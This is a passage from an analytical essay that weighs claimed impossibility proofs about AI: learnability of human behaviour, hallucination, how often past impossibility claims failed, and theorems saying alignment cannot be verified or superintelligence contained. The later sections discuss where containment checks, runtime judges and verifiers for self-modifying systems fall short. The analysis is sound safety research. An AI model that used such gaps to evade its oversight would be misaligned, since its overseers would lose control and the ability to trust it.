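*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) places the error in step 2. Dr. Ingenia's method is supposed to learn from human behaviour, but step 2 gives it data that may have nothing to do with people. The proof therefore does not rule out a method that learns well from human data and fails on other data.

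The proof does work if M must learn from any data that a computer can generate efficiently. But then it shows only that no method learns everything, which computer scientists had known in broad terms since the 1980s. For instance, if AES is as secure as cryptographers believe, nobody can learn to predict its output from examples without the key, but that does not prevent a machine from learning French.

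Guerzhoy also applies a test that works on many impossibility arguments, which is to check whether the argument proves too much. If the same reasoning would also prove something known to be false, at least one step must be wrong, even if nobody has found it. Nothing in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues depends on the data being human behaviour. If "human-like AI" were replaced with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a collection of labelled photographs, the proof would also rule out learning that task, which neural networks have done well since 2012.

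One could object that ImageNet is a single collection of limited size, whereas the theorem concerns what happens as situations grow more complex. Guerzhoy's other example avoids this problem. The same reasoning would make it intractable to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, which a program can find by adding up the pixels.

Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* uses phone autocorrect in the same way, since autocorrect also has to choose among a huge number of possibilities. But Gyges misdescribes the proof as an argument from the roughly 10²⁷⁰ possible situations in a 15-minute conversation. The proof rests on the reduction, and that number only illustrates how fast the possibilities grow.

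The mistake is to infer the difficulty of one case from the difficulty of the worst case. Sudoku is NP-complete, but that does not make newspaper puzzles hard. Similarly, some data are infeasible to learn from, but van Rooij and colleagues did not show that this is true of data on human behaviour.

One possible defence, which Guerzhoy traces to van Rooij, is that the proof does restrict the data, because a computer must be able to produce samples in polynomial time. This restriction still allows cipher output and nonsense strings that no person would write. Another defence is that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes functions that are hard to learn. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the written steps are part of the data. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, another person could not predict the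 result either.

The headline claim is unproved but has not been refuted, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-like AI is learnable. The proof could conceivably be repaired, but that would require an exact mathematical description of human behaviour and a way to deal with learners whose inductive bias happens to suit that behaviour.

When van Rooij and Guest announced their 2026 article *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, they repeated their claim that no amount of training can bring AI systems to human-level cognition. Radboud University quotes van Rooij's warning that researchers cannot use AI "as if it's a cheat code". That advice about how to study the mind could be sound even if their theorem does not support it.

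Their statement about existing systems is easier to check. A language model's basic training task is to predict what a person wrote next, which is a sample of human behaviour in a situation. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly predicted the last word of a passage 76% of the time in a standard test. Random guessing among tens of thousands of words would almost never succeed. This result contradicts the claim that such systems cannot do even slightly better than chance, although no result of this kind can contradict a theorem about ever-larger n, and language models still differ from people in many ways.

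In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced beings that use language. If producing such beings is intractable for any physical process, either the conjectures behind the intractability claim are false or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This is a problem for anyone who thinks no feasible process could produce human-level language. It does not show that training on human data will succeed, since evolution worked differently and took billions of years.

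### Whether mathematics can model intelligence

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the case from the book that Rapaport criticised. They argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems that mathematics can model only partially, and that computers cannot reproduce what nobody can model. Their main formal concept is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if averaging one case over a long time gives the same result as averaging many cases at one moment.

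They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the average wealth of many players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as she loses, and a win followed by a loss multiplies her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have more than $13,000 on average, because a few have won enormous sums, while the typical player has about 52 cents.

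The usual guarantees that a machine-learning system will do well on new data assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so that new situations always differ from past ones and the guarantees never apply. They conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible.

The arithmetic of the gamble and the point about guarantees are both correct, but the conclusion does not follow from them. A system without a guarantee may still work, as most software does. Non-ergodicity does not in itself prevent modelling either, because a program of a few lines models the gamble exactly. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is a simple case and say that it does not generalise to real complex systems, but their claim about those systems then rests on judgment.

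The argument also risks ruling out human intelligence, since people too learn from a limited past and face new situations. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain is entirely physical and that it responds suitably to such situations without preparation, which is what they call intelligence. They therefore need to explain why brains can do this and machines cannot.

One objection to the argument that a computer could in principle simulate any physical system is that nobody could obtain the equations and starting state for the roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles in a brain. This is a strong objection to copying a particular brain, but an intelligent machine need not copy a brain, just as an aeroplane need not copy a bird.

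They also address the theorem that a neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. They correctly note that the theorem assumes a fixed function to approximate and does not show that training will find the right weights. The theorem removes one argument against AI, that networks are too limited to represent the answer, but it does not show that AI will succeed.

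Much of Landgrebe and Smith's paper concerns benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI systems. OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions, a sign that these had been in the training data. Leading models at first scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark designed to limit such leaks, compared with more than 70% on the older one, but the new tasks were also harder. Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed tests do not show that models lack the ability, and that models keep improving on tests that resist leaks.

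Landgrebe and Smith make one testable prediction, that machines will fail on material absent from their training data. Two results from 2026 count against it. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture and the attack on HAWK were not in any training data, because nobody had found them before. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics and cryptography have fixed rules, unlike a negotiation or a friendship. Their claim survives only as an expert judgment about such open-ended situations.

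### Whether language models must make false statements

A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible statement that is false or unsupported. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) reviews several arguments that hallucination is unavoidable and adds another. These arguments rest on quite different theorems.

Ziwei Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that every language model of a certain kind must get at least one answer wrong. Their proof uses self-reference, as the halting proof does. It lists all such models and all questions, and defines the correct answer to question number i as anything other than what model number i outputs. The proof is sound, but its "correct" answers are chosen so that each model fails, and it counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. It also does not show how often models err on the questions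 people ask. Suzuki and colleagues found, according to Karpowicz, that hallucinations can become statistically negligible with enough high-quality training data.

Also in 2024, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a statistical limit on calibrated models, whose stated probabilities match how often they are right. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the share that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how much the data are missing. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a calibrated model that always gives a date will be wrong about roughly 20% of birthdays or more. The limit applies to a model after its first stage of training. Developers can then train it to decline such questions or let it look up the answer.

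Karpowicz describes a model's internal components as bidders in an auction, each with partial knowledge and competing to shape the answer. He proves that when they compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining them can meet four conditions at once: reporting their knowledge truthfully, adding no unearned confidence, keeping every relevant component involved, and giving the best answer the available knowledge allows.

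Language models can become overconfident by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose two components of a model each give a word a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The model adds their contributions on a logarithmic scale, which multiplies the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If both components relied on the same evidence, this increase is unjustified.

Karpowicz notes that his theorem concerns confidence under a particular way of accounting for each component's contribution, and that an overconfident answer can still be true. He also shows that, under certain conditions, a program can check whether an answer goes beyond what a given body of outside evidence supports, but not whether that evidence is true.

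None of these theorems shows that a language model must make false statements if it is allowed to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, use a calculator for arithmetic, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate if the database was correct, but it would be of little use.

Real systems make the same trade-off less drastically. In September 2025 OpenAI compared two of its models on a set of difficult factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of them, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. A version of GPT-5 declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Since GPT-5 got almost as many right, most of the answers it withheld would probably have been false.

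## How far past cases bear on a new claim

One could estimate the odds that a new impossibility claim is false from the share of past claims that turned out to be false. That share depends heavily on how one selects the past claims.

### Why lists of cases mislead

People remember experts' wrong claims of impossibility better than their correct ones. Newcomb's verdict on flying machines is a stock example of a bad prediction, but hardly anyone mentions that he was right to reject making rain with dynamite. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, points out that somebody who looks for four clear expert errors about technology will probably find them whether experts are right 99% of the time or only 1%. Among 10,000 such verdicts, there would be 100 errors to choose from in the first case and 9,900 in the second. Four errors in a random sample of four would be far stronger evidence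 that experts are unreliable, because the chance of drawing them is one in 100 million if experts are right 99% of the time and 96% if they are right 1% of the time.

Counts of past cases also shift towards "refuted" over time, because a single success refutes an impossibility claim, while a claim that lacks a proof stays unconfirmed however many attempts fail. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, implies that nobody can find a polynomial map of a certain kind that has no inverse. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented one in three dimensions, which he had found with an AI model. Kevin Buzzard, who works on computer-checked proofs, told Fortune (2026) that the result had passed a check in Lean.

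Suppose that 80 of 100 unproved claims are true, and that each year researchers refute a tenth of the remaining false ones. After 20 years, they will have refuted about 18 claims, and the other 82 will still be unsettled. Counting only the settled claims gives a failure rate of 100%. Counting all 100 gives 18%, which can rise but never fall. Bernstein's count of 33 broken ciphers out of 69 can also only rise.

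Some false claims escape the count because people stop looking for ways to do what they think is impossible. In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, Gwern repeats the story of Erik Zeeman, who tried for almost ten years to prove a conjecture about knots, then tried to disprove it and succeeded within hours. A provocative claim of impossibility can instead prompt someone to look. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Aird quotes, writes that Rutherford's remark about moonshine grated on Szilard and inspired him to search for a way to release atomic energy. Nobody knows how many false claims survive because no one looked for a counterexample, so this bias has no simple correction.

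### The dispute over expert pessimism

In *Overconfident Pessimism*, Muehlhauser describes conversations with leading scientists who agreed that the future is very hard to predict, then confidently said that a particular technology was more than 50 years away. He considers this incoherent, because people who know little about when a technology will arrive can't rule out that it will arrive soon. He suggests that experts study a problem closely, see no way to solve it, and mistake not knowing how for knowing that the problem is very hard. One of his examples is the mathematician George Pólya, who thought nobody could ever build a machine that draws probabilistic inferences. Thirty-four years later, Judea Pearl's work set off a wave of AI research on such machines.

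Muehlhauser quotes a similar argument by Yudkowsky, that flight and atomic energy looked 50 years away or impossible when they were a century away, and still looked that way when they were five years away. If this is typical, an expert's impression of how far away an advance is contains almost no information. A reader objected that Yudkowsky had cherry-picked his examples, since the moon landing looked only a few years away five years before it happened. Muehlhauser agreed that people can predict some advances, and added that people who followed computer chess had foreseen that machines would overtake humans before 2000.

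Another reader asked how Muehlhauser could call the scientists overconfident without counting their pessimistic predictions that had come true. Muehlhauser accepted the point and withdrew the accusation, though he still thought overconfidence might be part of the problem.

Ord argues in *The Precipice* that eminent scientists' record of dismissing technologies is not good enough to bet our lives on. Aird agrees but thinks that Ord and Yudkowsky overstate their evidence, which consists largely of the same few stories about nuclear energy and flight. Fermi's "remote possibility" meant 10%, and a good forecaster's 10% possibilities should come true one time in ten. Wilbur Wright's supposed 1901 prediction that people would not fly for 50 years comes from a speech he gave in 1908. He may have misremembered or embellished the remark, or made it in a moment of frustration. A reader replied that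 an expert who calls a 10% chance remote leaves the public as badly informed as one who is wrong.

Lists of bad predictions can also be wrong about what somebody predicted. In a comment on *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, Muehlhauser listed Mortimer Taube, who had denied in 1960 that machines could play chess. Another reader pointed out that by "playing" Taube meant having something like a human player's experience of the game, rather than choosing good moves. Muehlhauser then marked the entry as apparently wrong.

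Aird is right that these stories cannot show how often experts err. But Ord's conclusion holds even if experts who call something impossible are wrong only 1% of the time, because that is too often when a mistake could kill millions of people. Hand-picked cases also carry more weight when there are few to pick from. If only 100 technologies have been as important as flight and nuclear energy, leading experts dismissed at least 2% of them shortly before they arrived.

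### Counting whole populations

A complete set of cases, such as Bernstein's 69 submissions, avoids hand-picking. Paul Erdős left a much larger set in the problems he posed in papers and letters, often with prize money attached (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, charts the database of these problems that Thomas Bloom and Terence Tao maintain. On 17 October 2026 it had 1,221 entries, of which 336 were proved, 139 disproved, 101 solved in some other way and 645 unresolved. Of the 475 entries marked proved or disproved, 29% were false.

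This figure does not measure how often experts' beliefs fail. Some entries are questions on which nobody had a firm opinion, and "proved" means only that the answer is yes, as Bloom's page for *Erdős Problem #143* makes clear. The wording of a problem can also change the count. One problem asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test for AI systems, represents it as three conjectures, one for each number not yet ruled out. At least two of these must be false, regardless of what anyone believed.

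*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. That is 21%, somewhat similar to the share in the first large set. The 372 results cover only the problems the AI model could handle, out of about 4,000 it attempted, and some of the other results disprove a statement without giving a counterexample. Even so, both sets suggest that a mathematical conjecture is more likely to be true than a list of famous refutations would imply.

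A good record can also go out of date, as data on how long conjectures stay open show. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal analyzed conjectures listed on Wikipedia, using a statistical method that includes unresolved ones by counting how long they have been open so far. The results fit a half-life of 117 years, which means an open conjecture has about a 6% chance of being resolved in any given decade, however old it is. Bergal warns that people may forget old unsolved conjectures and that especially hard ones may be more memorable.

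For Epoch AI's test, Bloom chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting Erdős conjectures that were still open in August 2026. At the 117-year half-life, which comes from a time when only people were searching for solutions, about 0.1 of them would be resolved in three months. By 29 October, people and AI systems had resolved 17, many of them in OpenAI's October release. The half-life comes from a different collection that is not strictly comparable, but a gap of more than a hundredfold is hard to attribute to that difference.

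### The chance that an argument is wrong

Even an argument that rules something out completely leaves some chance that it will happen, because the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

If X is the event in question and A means that the argument about it is sound, then P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A). Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed. If the chance of a disaster given a flawed report is also one in a thousand, the total chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. When a report calls X impossible, P(X|A) is 0, but P(X) still includes the second term, which is the chance that the argument is flawed and X happens.

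Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the background theory, in the model of the particular situation, and in the calculation. Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the theory, but their model left out reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Checking the calculation would not have revealed the omission. Gwern quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, whom a physicist asked to check the arithmetic in a wartime estimate of whether the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming told him that the arithmetic seemed correct but that he could not vouch for the formulas, and the physicist replied that he had only wanted the arithmetic checked.

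A second, independent argument reduces the doubt. One safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, argued that any tiny black hole the collider made would quickly evaporate. In case that theory was wrong, the study also argued that black holes dangerous to the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1% chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of both failing would be 1 in 10,000. Ten arguments that rest on the same doubtful assumption would all fail if it were false.

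### Errors in published proofs

The formula requires an estimate of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. This is a lower bound on the share of flawed papers, since many are never retracted. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport went through 51 reviews that George Bergman, an unusually careful reader, wrote of mathematics papers, and judged that a third of the papers contained an incorrect proof or result. In a longer note, Lamport describes these as serious errors that were not easy to correct. The sample is small and comes from one reviewer.

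Theorems seem much more reliable than their proofs. Gwern found many more bad proofs of true theorems, like Wantzel's, than accepted theorems that were false. German publishers hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct the mistakes in David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition. Over three years, she repaired all but one of the papers without major changes to the theorems. Aaronson reports in *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers* that none of the four substantive errors he had earlier admitted to in his published papers affected their main messages.

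Occasionally an accepted proof turns out to be wrong. In 1908 Josip Plemelj published a solution to one of Hilbert's problems, about differential equations, and mathematicians accepted it until Andrei Bolibruch found a counterexample in 1989. Bernstein's list of faulty proofs includes a 2004 security proof for the encryption method OCB2, which became an international standard. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found the error and published practical attacks.

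Gwern admits that the evidence is anecdotal. One possible explanation is that mathematicians have a good sense of which statements are true and mostly try to prove those. The philosopher Anders Sandberg, whom Gwern quotes, suspects that people have this sense only in their own field and lack it in messy subjects such as risk assessment. If so, theorems about engineered systems may be less reliable than theorems in pure mathematics.

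### From the theorem to the goal

A theorem can be true and still not limit what people want to do, as with trisection and agreement between computers. The formula should therefore also include the probability that the formal task matches the practical goal. They match if nobody could reach the goal without doing what the theorem rules out.

Suppose that a proof is 98% likely to be sound, or at least to have a true conclusion. That would be about right if a third of proofs had serious errors and 5% of those proofs supported false theorems. Suppose also that the task has a 20% chance of matching the goal. The theorem then blocks the goal with probability 0.98 × 0.20 = 0.196. In the remaining 80.4% of cases the theorem is irrelevant, but the goal may be out of reach for other reasons, say with probability 30%. The total is

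0.196 + 0.804 × 0.30 ≈ 0.44.

These inputs are invented, but they show which of them matters most.

| Chance that the task matches the goal | Chance that the goal is out of reach |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 5% | 33% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 90% | 92% |
| 100% | 99% |

With a 20% match, a computer check that raised the soundness of the proof to 100% would change the estimate by less than half a percentage point. Lowering the soundness to 67% would reduce the estimate only to 39%. If somebody shows that the argument proves too much, as Guerzhoy did with the proof about human-like AI, it adds nothing and the estimate returns to 30%.

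Even in mathematics, it can be uncertain whether a proved statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete proof in Lean, but as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

No one has measured how often the tasks in impossibility theorems match practical goals. The theorems on trisection, consensus and privacy suggest that mismatches are common, but these cases are well known partly because people found ways around the theorems. A better way to judge a new claim is to check whether a change of tools or standards would avoid its particular theorem and still satisfy the people who want the result.

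### Flying machines or perpetual motion

The 30% in the example usually comes from a reference class, a set of past cases that someone considers similar to the new one. A technology's supporters will choose flying machines and its critics will choose perpetual motion, and both can find real similarities.

Counting failed attempts does not settle whether the flying machine or the perpetual motion machine is the better comparison for a new claim. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes. After 200 failures, it gives 1 in 202 for either machine.

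The reasons past impossibility arguments failed are more informative. Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that pessimists tend to focus on one way something might happen and overlook that only one of many ways has to work. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. There were several possible routes to a flying machine, such as a lighter engine or a different wing. More designs don't improve the odds of perpetual motion, because the same law rules out all of them.

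Pessimism can also be reasonable when no law forbids the goal. A reader of *Overconfident Pessimism* gave the example of practical travel at nearly the speed of light in the near future. Engineers know roughly how much energy this would take and how much every practical method of propulsion can supply, which is far too little. Le Conte had no comparable figures for future engines.

The choice of reference class matters most when it is doubtful that a theorem applies. If the theorem has a 20% chance of applying, a class that puts the chance of other obstacles at 5% gives a 24% overall chance of an obstacle, while one that puts it at 95% gives 96%. If the theorem has a 90% chance of applying, the same two classes give 89% and 99%.

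## Proofs that alignment cannot be verified or guaranteed

Several papers argue from theorems that nobody can verify or guarantee that an AI system is aligned. Most of these theorems also limit ordinary program checkers. The argument usually runs as follows:

1. Alignment is a non-trivial property of behaviour, since some systems have it and others do not.
2. An advanced AI system can run any program on inputs of any length.
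3. A verifier must always give an answer and must never be wrong.
4. By Rice's theorem, no verifier therefore works for all such systems.

Rice's theorem implies that alignment is unsolvable only if safety requires a verifier that works for all systems, which the theorem does not establish. A system can be aligned even if nobody can prove it, just as Fermat's last theorem was true before Wiles proved it. A more plausible premise is that nobody should deploy a powerful system without good evidence that it is safe, but this requires evidence about that system, not a method that works for all systems.

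### Predicting harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the argument to harm. Its proof uses the same construction as the proof of Rice's theorem. For any program T and input I, one can write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T halts on I, so a checker that could always predict harm would solve the halting problem.

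This proof is correct. Alfonseca and colleagues infer from it that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. They assume that a superintelligence can run any program and has at least one harmful action available. They also define containment as stopping the machine when it would do harm and letting it run otherwise. Without the requirement to let it run, switching the machine off would count as containment.

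A cautious control method could block every program that contains the harmful action. It would never let the program in the proof do harm, but it would block it needlessly when T runs forever and the program never reaches the harmful step. The theorem thus rules out error-free containment, as Cohen's argument ruled out error-free virus detection. In practice, though, a control method can't always tell which actions are harmful. An email can be harmless or start a bank run, depending on what it says and who reads it, so a method that blocks everything doubtful might leave little of use.

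The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, is much stronger than the theorem supports. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about containment, notes that the proof covers only the case of arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate solutions are possible, with an error rate that could at best be arbitrarily small but not zero.

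The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge pointed out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers need to understand particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

That reply is incomplete, because the halting problem can arise within a single program. The harmful program in the proof is one fixed program that takes T and I as input, and no checker can predict its behaviour for every input. CSER therefore adds that developers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs. A less drastic option is to limit what such programs can do. A web browser runs code from any website without predicting whether it will halt, but restricts its access to the user's files and lets the user close a page that hangs.

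### Testing a system from outside

Language models have limited input length and finite numerical precision, so strictly speaking they cannot run every program. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) acknowledges this and adds results that do not depend on undecidability. It concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast (running in polynomial time) for all systems, although any two of these properties can be achieved together.

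The first result is that, for a common type of neural network, deciding whether even a simple property holds on every input is as hard as an NP-complete problem. If P ≠ NP, a sound and complete verifier must therefore be slow on some networks. Those could be networks built to encode a hard puzzle, so the theorem does not show that verification is slow for the networks people train. However, verification is also slow in practice. Agarwal reports that exact tools work for moderate-sized components such as embedded controllers, which are far smaller than a large language model.

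The second result concerns the evidence available to a fast verifier, which can try only a limited number of inputs. Two systems that agree on all of those inputs may differ elsewhere. Agarwal illustrates this with systems that each have a threshold θ between 0 and 1. A system outputs 1 if its input is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05, so that it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 behave differently only on inputs between those two numbers. A verifier that never tries such an input must give both systems the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them.

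The example also exposes two gaps. First, a verifier that knows the definition of alignment can try the input 0.05. The output is 1 if θ is below 0.05 and 0 if it is above, so one test settles every case except θ = 0.05. Agarwal's general bound on the verifier's mistakes avoids this by moving the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems after the verifier has chosen its tests. The second gap is more important. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, and a verifier that can read θ needs no tests, but the proof lets the verifier use only the system's outputs.

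The second result therefore holds for people who can only observe a system from outside, such as a customer who sends prompts to a chatbot. The chatbot's developer can also see the billions of numbers inside it, although nobody can yet reliably predict its behavior from them.

Agarwal also ran an experiment on a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The property to verify was that the output is at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. A fast, sound method that tracks the range of values each unit can take certified regions covering up to 49% of the square but failed at 64% and above. This mostly shows the weakness of that method, although Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the theory. The 32 units divide the square into at most 529 pieces, and the output is linear on each piece, so an exact verifier needs to check only the corners of the pieces. The network also got about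 5% of a grid of test points wrong, so it may not have had the property at all.

Agarwal advises anyone who claims that a system is safe to state which inputs the claim covers, what error rate it allows and what it leaves out. This advice is sound whatever one thinks of the proofs.

### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that aligning AI systems through machine learning is a logical contradiction. People use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules of good behaviour. According to Yao, a system can learn to be safe only from examples that cover all those rules, and producing the examples would require the list. The same argument would imply that neural networks cannot learn to recognise cats, because nobody can list the rules for that either, yet they do learn it from examples. They also make mistakes, so the argument might count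 against perfect safety, but not against safety to a lower standard.

Yao also offers five mathematical arguments, one of which concerns verification. Given a logical formula with m on–off variables, one can build a system that behaves safely on exactly those m-bit inputs that make the formula true. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every input, and deciding that is intractable if P ≠ NP. If the formula is ever false, the system fails on at least one of the 2ᵐ inputs, so the proof also covers verifiers that tolerate error rates below 2⁻ᵐ.

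Yao states that the proof covers the error rate of one in a billion that people might demand of a high-stakes system. But for m-bit inputs the proof covers only error rates below 2⁻ᵐ, so it covers one in a billion only if inputs are shorter than 30 bits, or about four characters of text. There are then at most 537 million inputs, and a computer can try them all. For 100-bit inputs, the proof covers only error rates below about 8 × 10⁻³¹, which nobody demands of any machine.

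Another argument is that the safe settings of a neural network have zero volume among all possible settings, so a random choice would never hit one. Yao's proof starts from a safe setting and changes it slightly until the safety margin falls below the required level. This works only if the starting setting has exactly the required margin. Suppose a boiler must switch off at 95°C or below. A setting of 90°C stays safe if somebody turns the dial by one degree, and the safe settings fill a range. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold. If safe policies had zero volume, the expected number would be zero. Yao also claims that training will always miss the safe settings and that no finite amount of data can lead to them, but both claims depend on the same error.

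Yao also calculates that only one in 2^(2ᵐ) of the possible yes-or-no functions on m bits is safe, assuming that exactly one function is safe. By the same count, almost no function adds two numbers correctly, but engineers easily build calculators because they do not choose functions at random.

The argument about rare disasters is better. A system needs about a million real cases or more to learn from experience about a one-in-a-million event. Pilots avoid this problem by practising engine failures in simulators. AI developers can construct training examples in a similar way, but only for disasters that someone has thought of.

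Finally, Yao argues that training for capability works against safety because it smooths over the sharp exceptions that safety requires. Yao only sketches this argument informally, so it is a judgment rather than a theorem.

### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, grants that exhaustive search could in principle verify any one fixed, finite system. He argues that this does not help with a system that rewrites itself, because the guarantee would have to hold for every finite system it might become. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can decide, for every statement in a certain logical language, whether it is true of all finite structures. This would be an obstacle if a verifier had to handle every such statement, but the developers of one AI system need to cover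 only the versions it can turn into.

His main new theorem concerns a rule that turns any program into a modified successor. He assumes that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe and that a few technical conditions hold. Under these assumptions, no verifier can tell for every program whether the successor keeps the original's safety status. The proof is correct and applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status.

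He concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will remain safe, and that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. This does not follow, because the theorem covers all programs, including those whose safety is unknown, and the hard cases may all be among those, as they are in his own example. There, "safe" means halting on every input, and the rule makes each program run forever on every input except possibly 0, so every successor is unsafe. A verifier that always predicts the loss of safety is therefore right about every program known to be safe.

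Developers can also require that a system install a new version of itself only if a fixed checker accepts a proof that the new version meets the specification. If the checker is correct, such a system can change indefinitely and still meet its specification. The developers of seL4 already do something similar when they update the kernel's proof along with its code. However, the checker also rejects safe improvements that nobody can prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting self-modification avoids his theorem, but regards a restricted system as less than fully general.

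He also argues that one AI system cannot solve the problem by supervising another, because an adequate supervisor would have to be just as general and would need its own supervisor. Coq's small proof checker is a counterexample, because it only has to check the proof, and whoever writes the proof does the hard part. But nobody has written such a proof for a large language model.

### Would the proofs also ground aircraft?

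Guerzhoy tested the proof about human-like AI by asking whether it proves too much, and we can test these arguments the same way. Correct behaviour is a non-trivial property of flight-control software too, and no verifier can decide it for every possible C program. If trust required a verifier that works for all programs, nobody could trust the software of any airliner. Yet Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 was free of certain errors. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) noted in an earlier version of their paper that people already run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of absolute safety.

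The premise that safety requires a universal verifier is therefore false, at least for the kind of safety that passengers accept. But this does not show that AI systems are as trustworthy as aircraft software. The A340's programmers avoided features that are hard to analyse, and they knew what the software was supposed to do. Yao argues that safety engineers normally list the possible hazards, write a complete specification, test the whole range of operating conditions and insist on predictable behaviour, and that developers of advanced AI do none of these things. This argument is stronger than the five mathematical ones, but it concerns current engineering practice, which can change.

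### Building systems that are easier to check

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, takes a more moderate position. He grants that the worst-case theorems do not cover every restricted system and that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals, but he denies that anyone can guarantee alignment in open-ended use, where a system encounters situations its developers did not foresee. He reports that Ball and colleagues proved in 2026 that filtering a system's inputs and outputs also has computational limits.

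One response is to build only AI systems that always halt, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. An ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed amount of computation for each input. If its inputs are L bits long, a verifier could run it on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and pass each output to a program that approves or rejects it. Alignment is then decidable, but for inputs of 1,000 characters the verifier would need about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ runs.

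Melo and colleagues therefore also suggest running the judge while the system is in use and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless default answer. Everything the system outputs then has the judge's approval, even though nobody has verified the network. This bypasses the undecidability result completely, but someone must still write a judge that recognises every unacceptable output. Melo and colleagues concede that this is the main difficulty, and that making alignment decidable does not make a system aligned.

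They also point out that an agent can undo the guarantee, because it calls a language model repeatedly and the whole process may run forever even if every call halts. Limiting the number of calls fixes this, but it does not help the judge recognise a harmful plan whose individual steps all look innocent.

Other researchers certify parts of a system. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes several certificates for software built around a language model, including one for how sensitive a text's numerical representation is to edits. That certificate is sound, but its central condition held for only 20–30% of short adversarial queries, compared with 98–100% of long paragraphs. Such a guarantee is useful for a program that summarises reports, but much less useful for one that strangers are trying to manipulate.

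### Accepting a small failure rate

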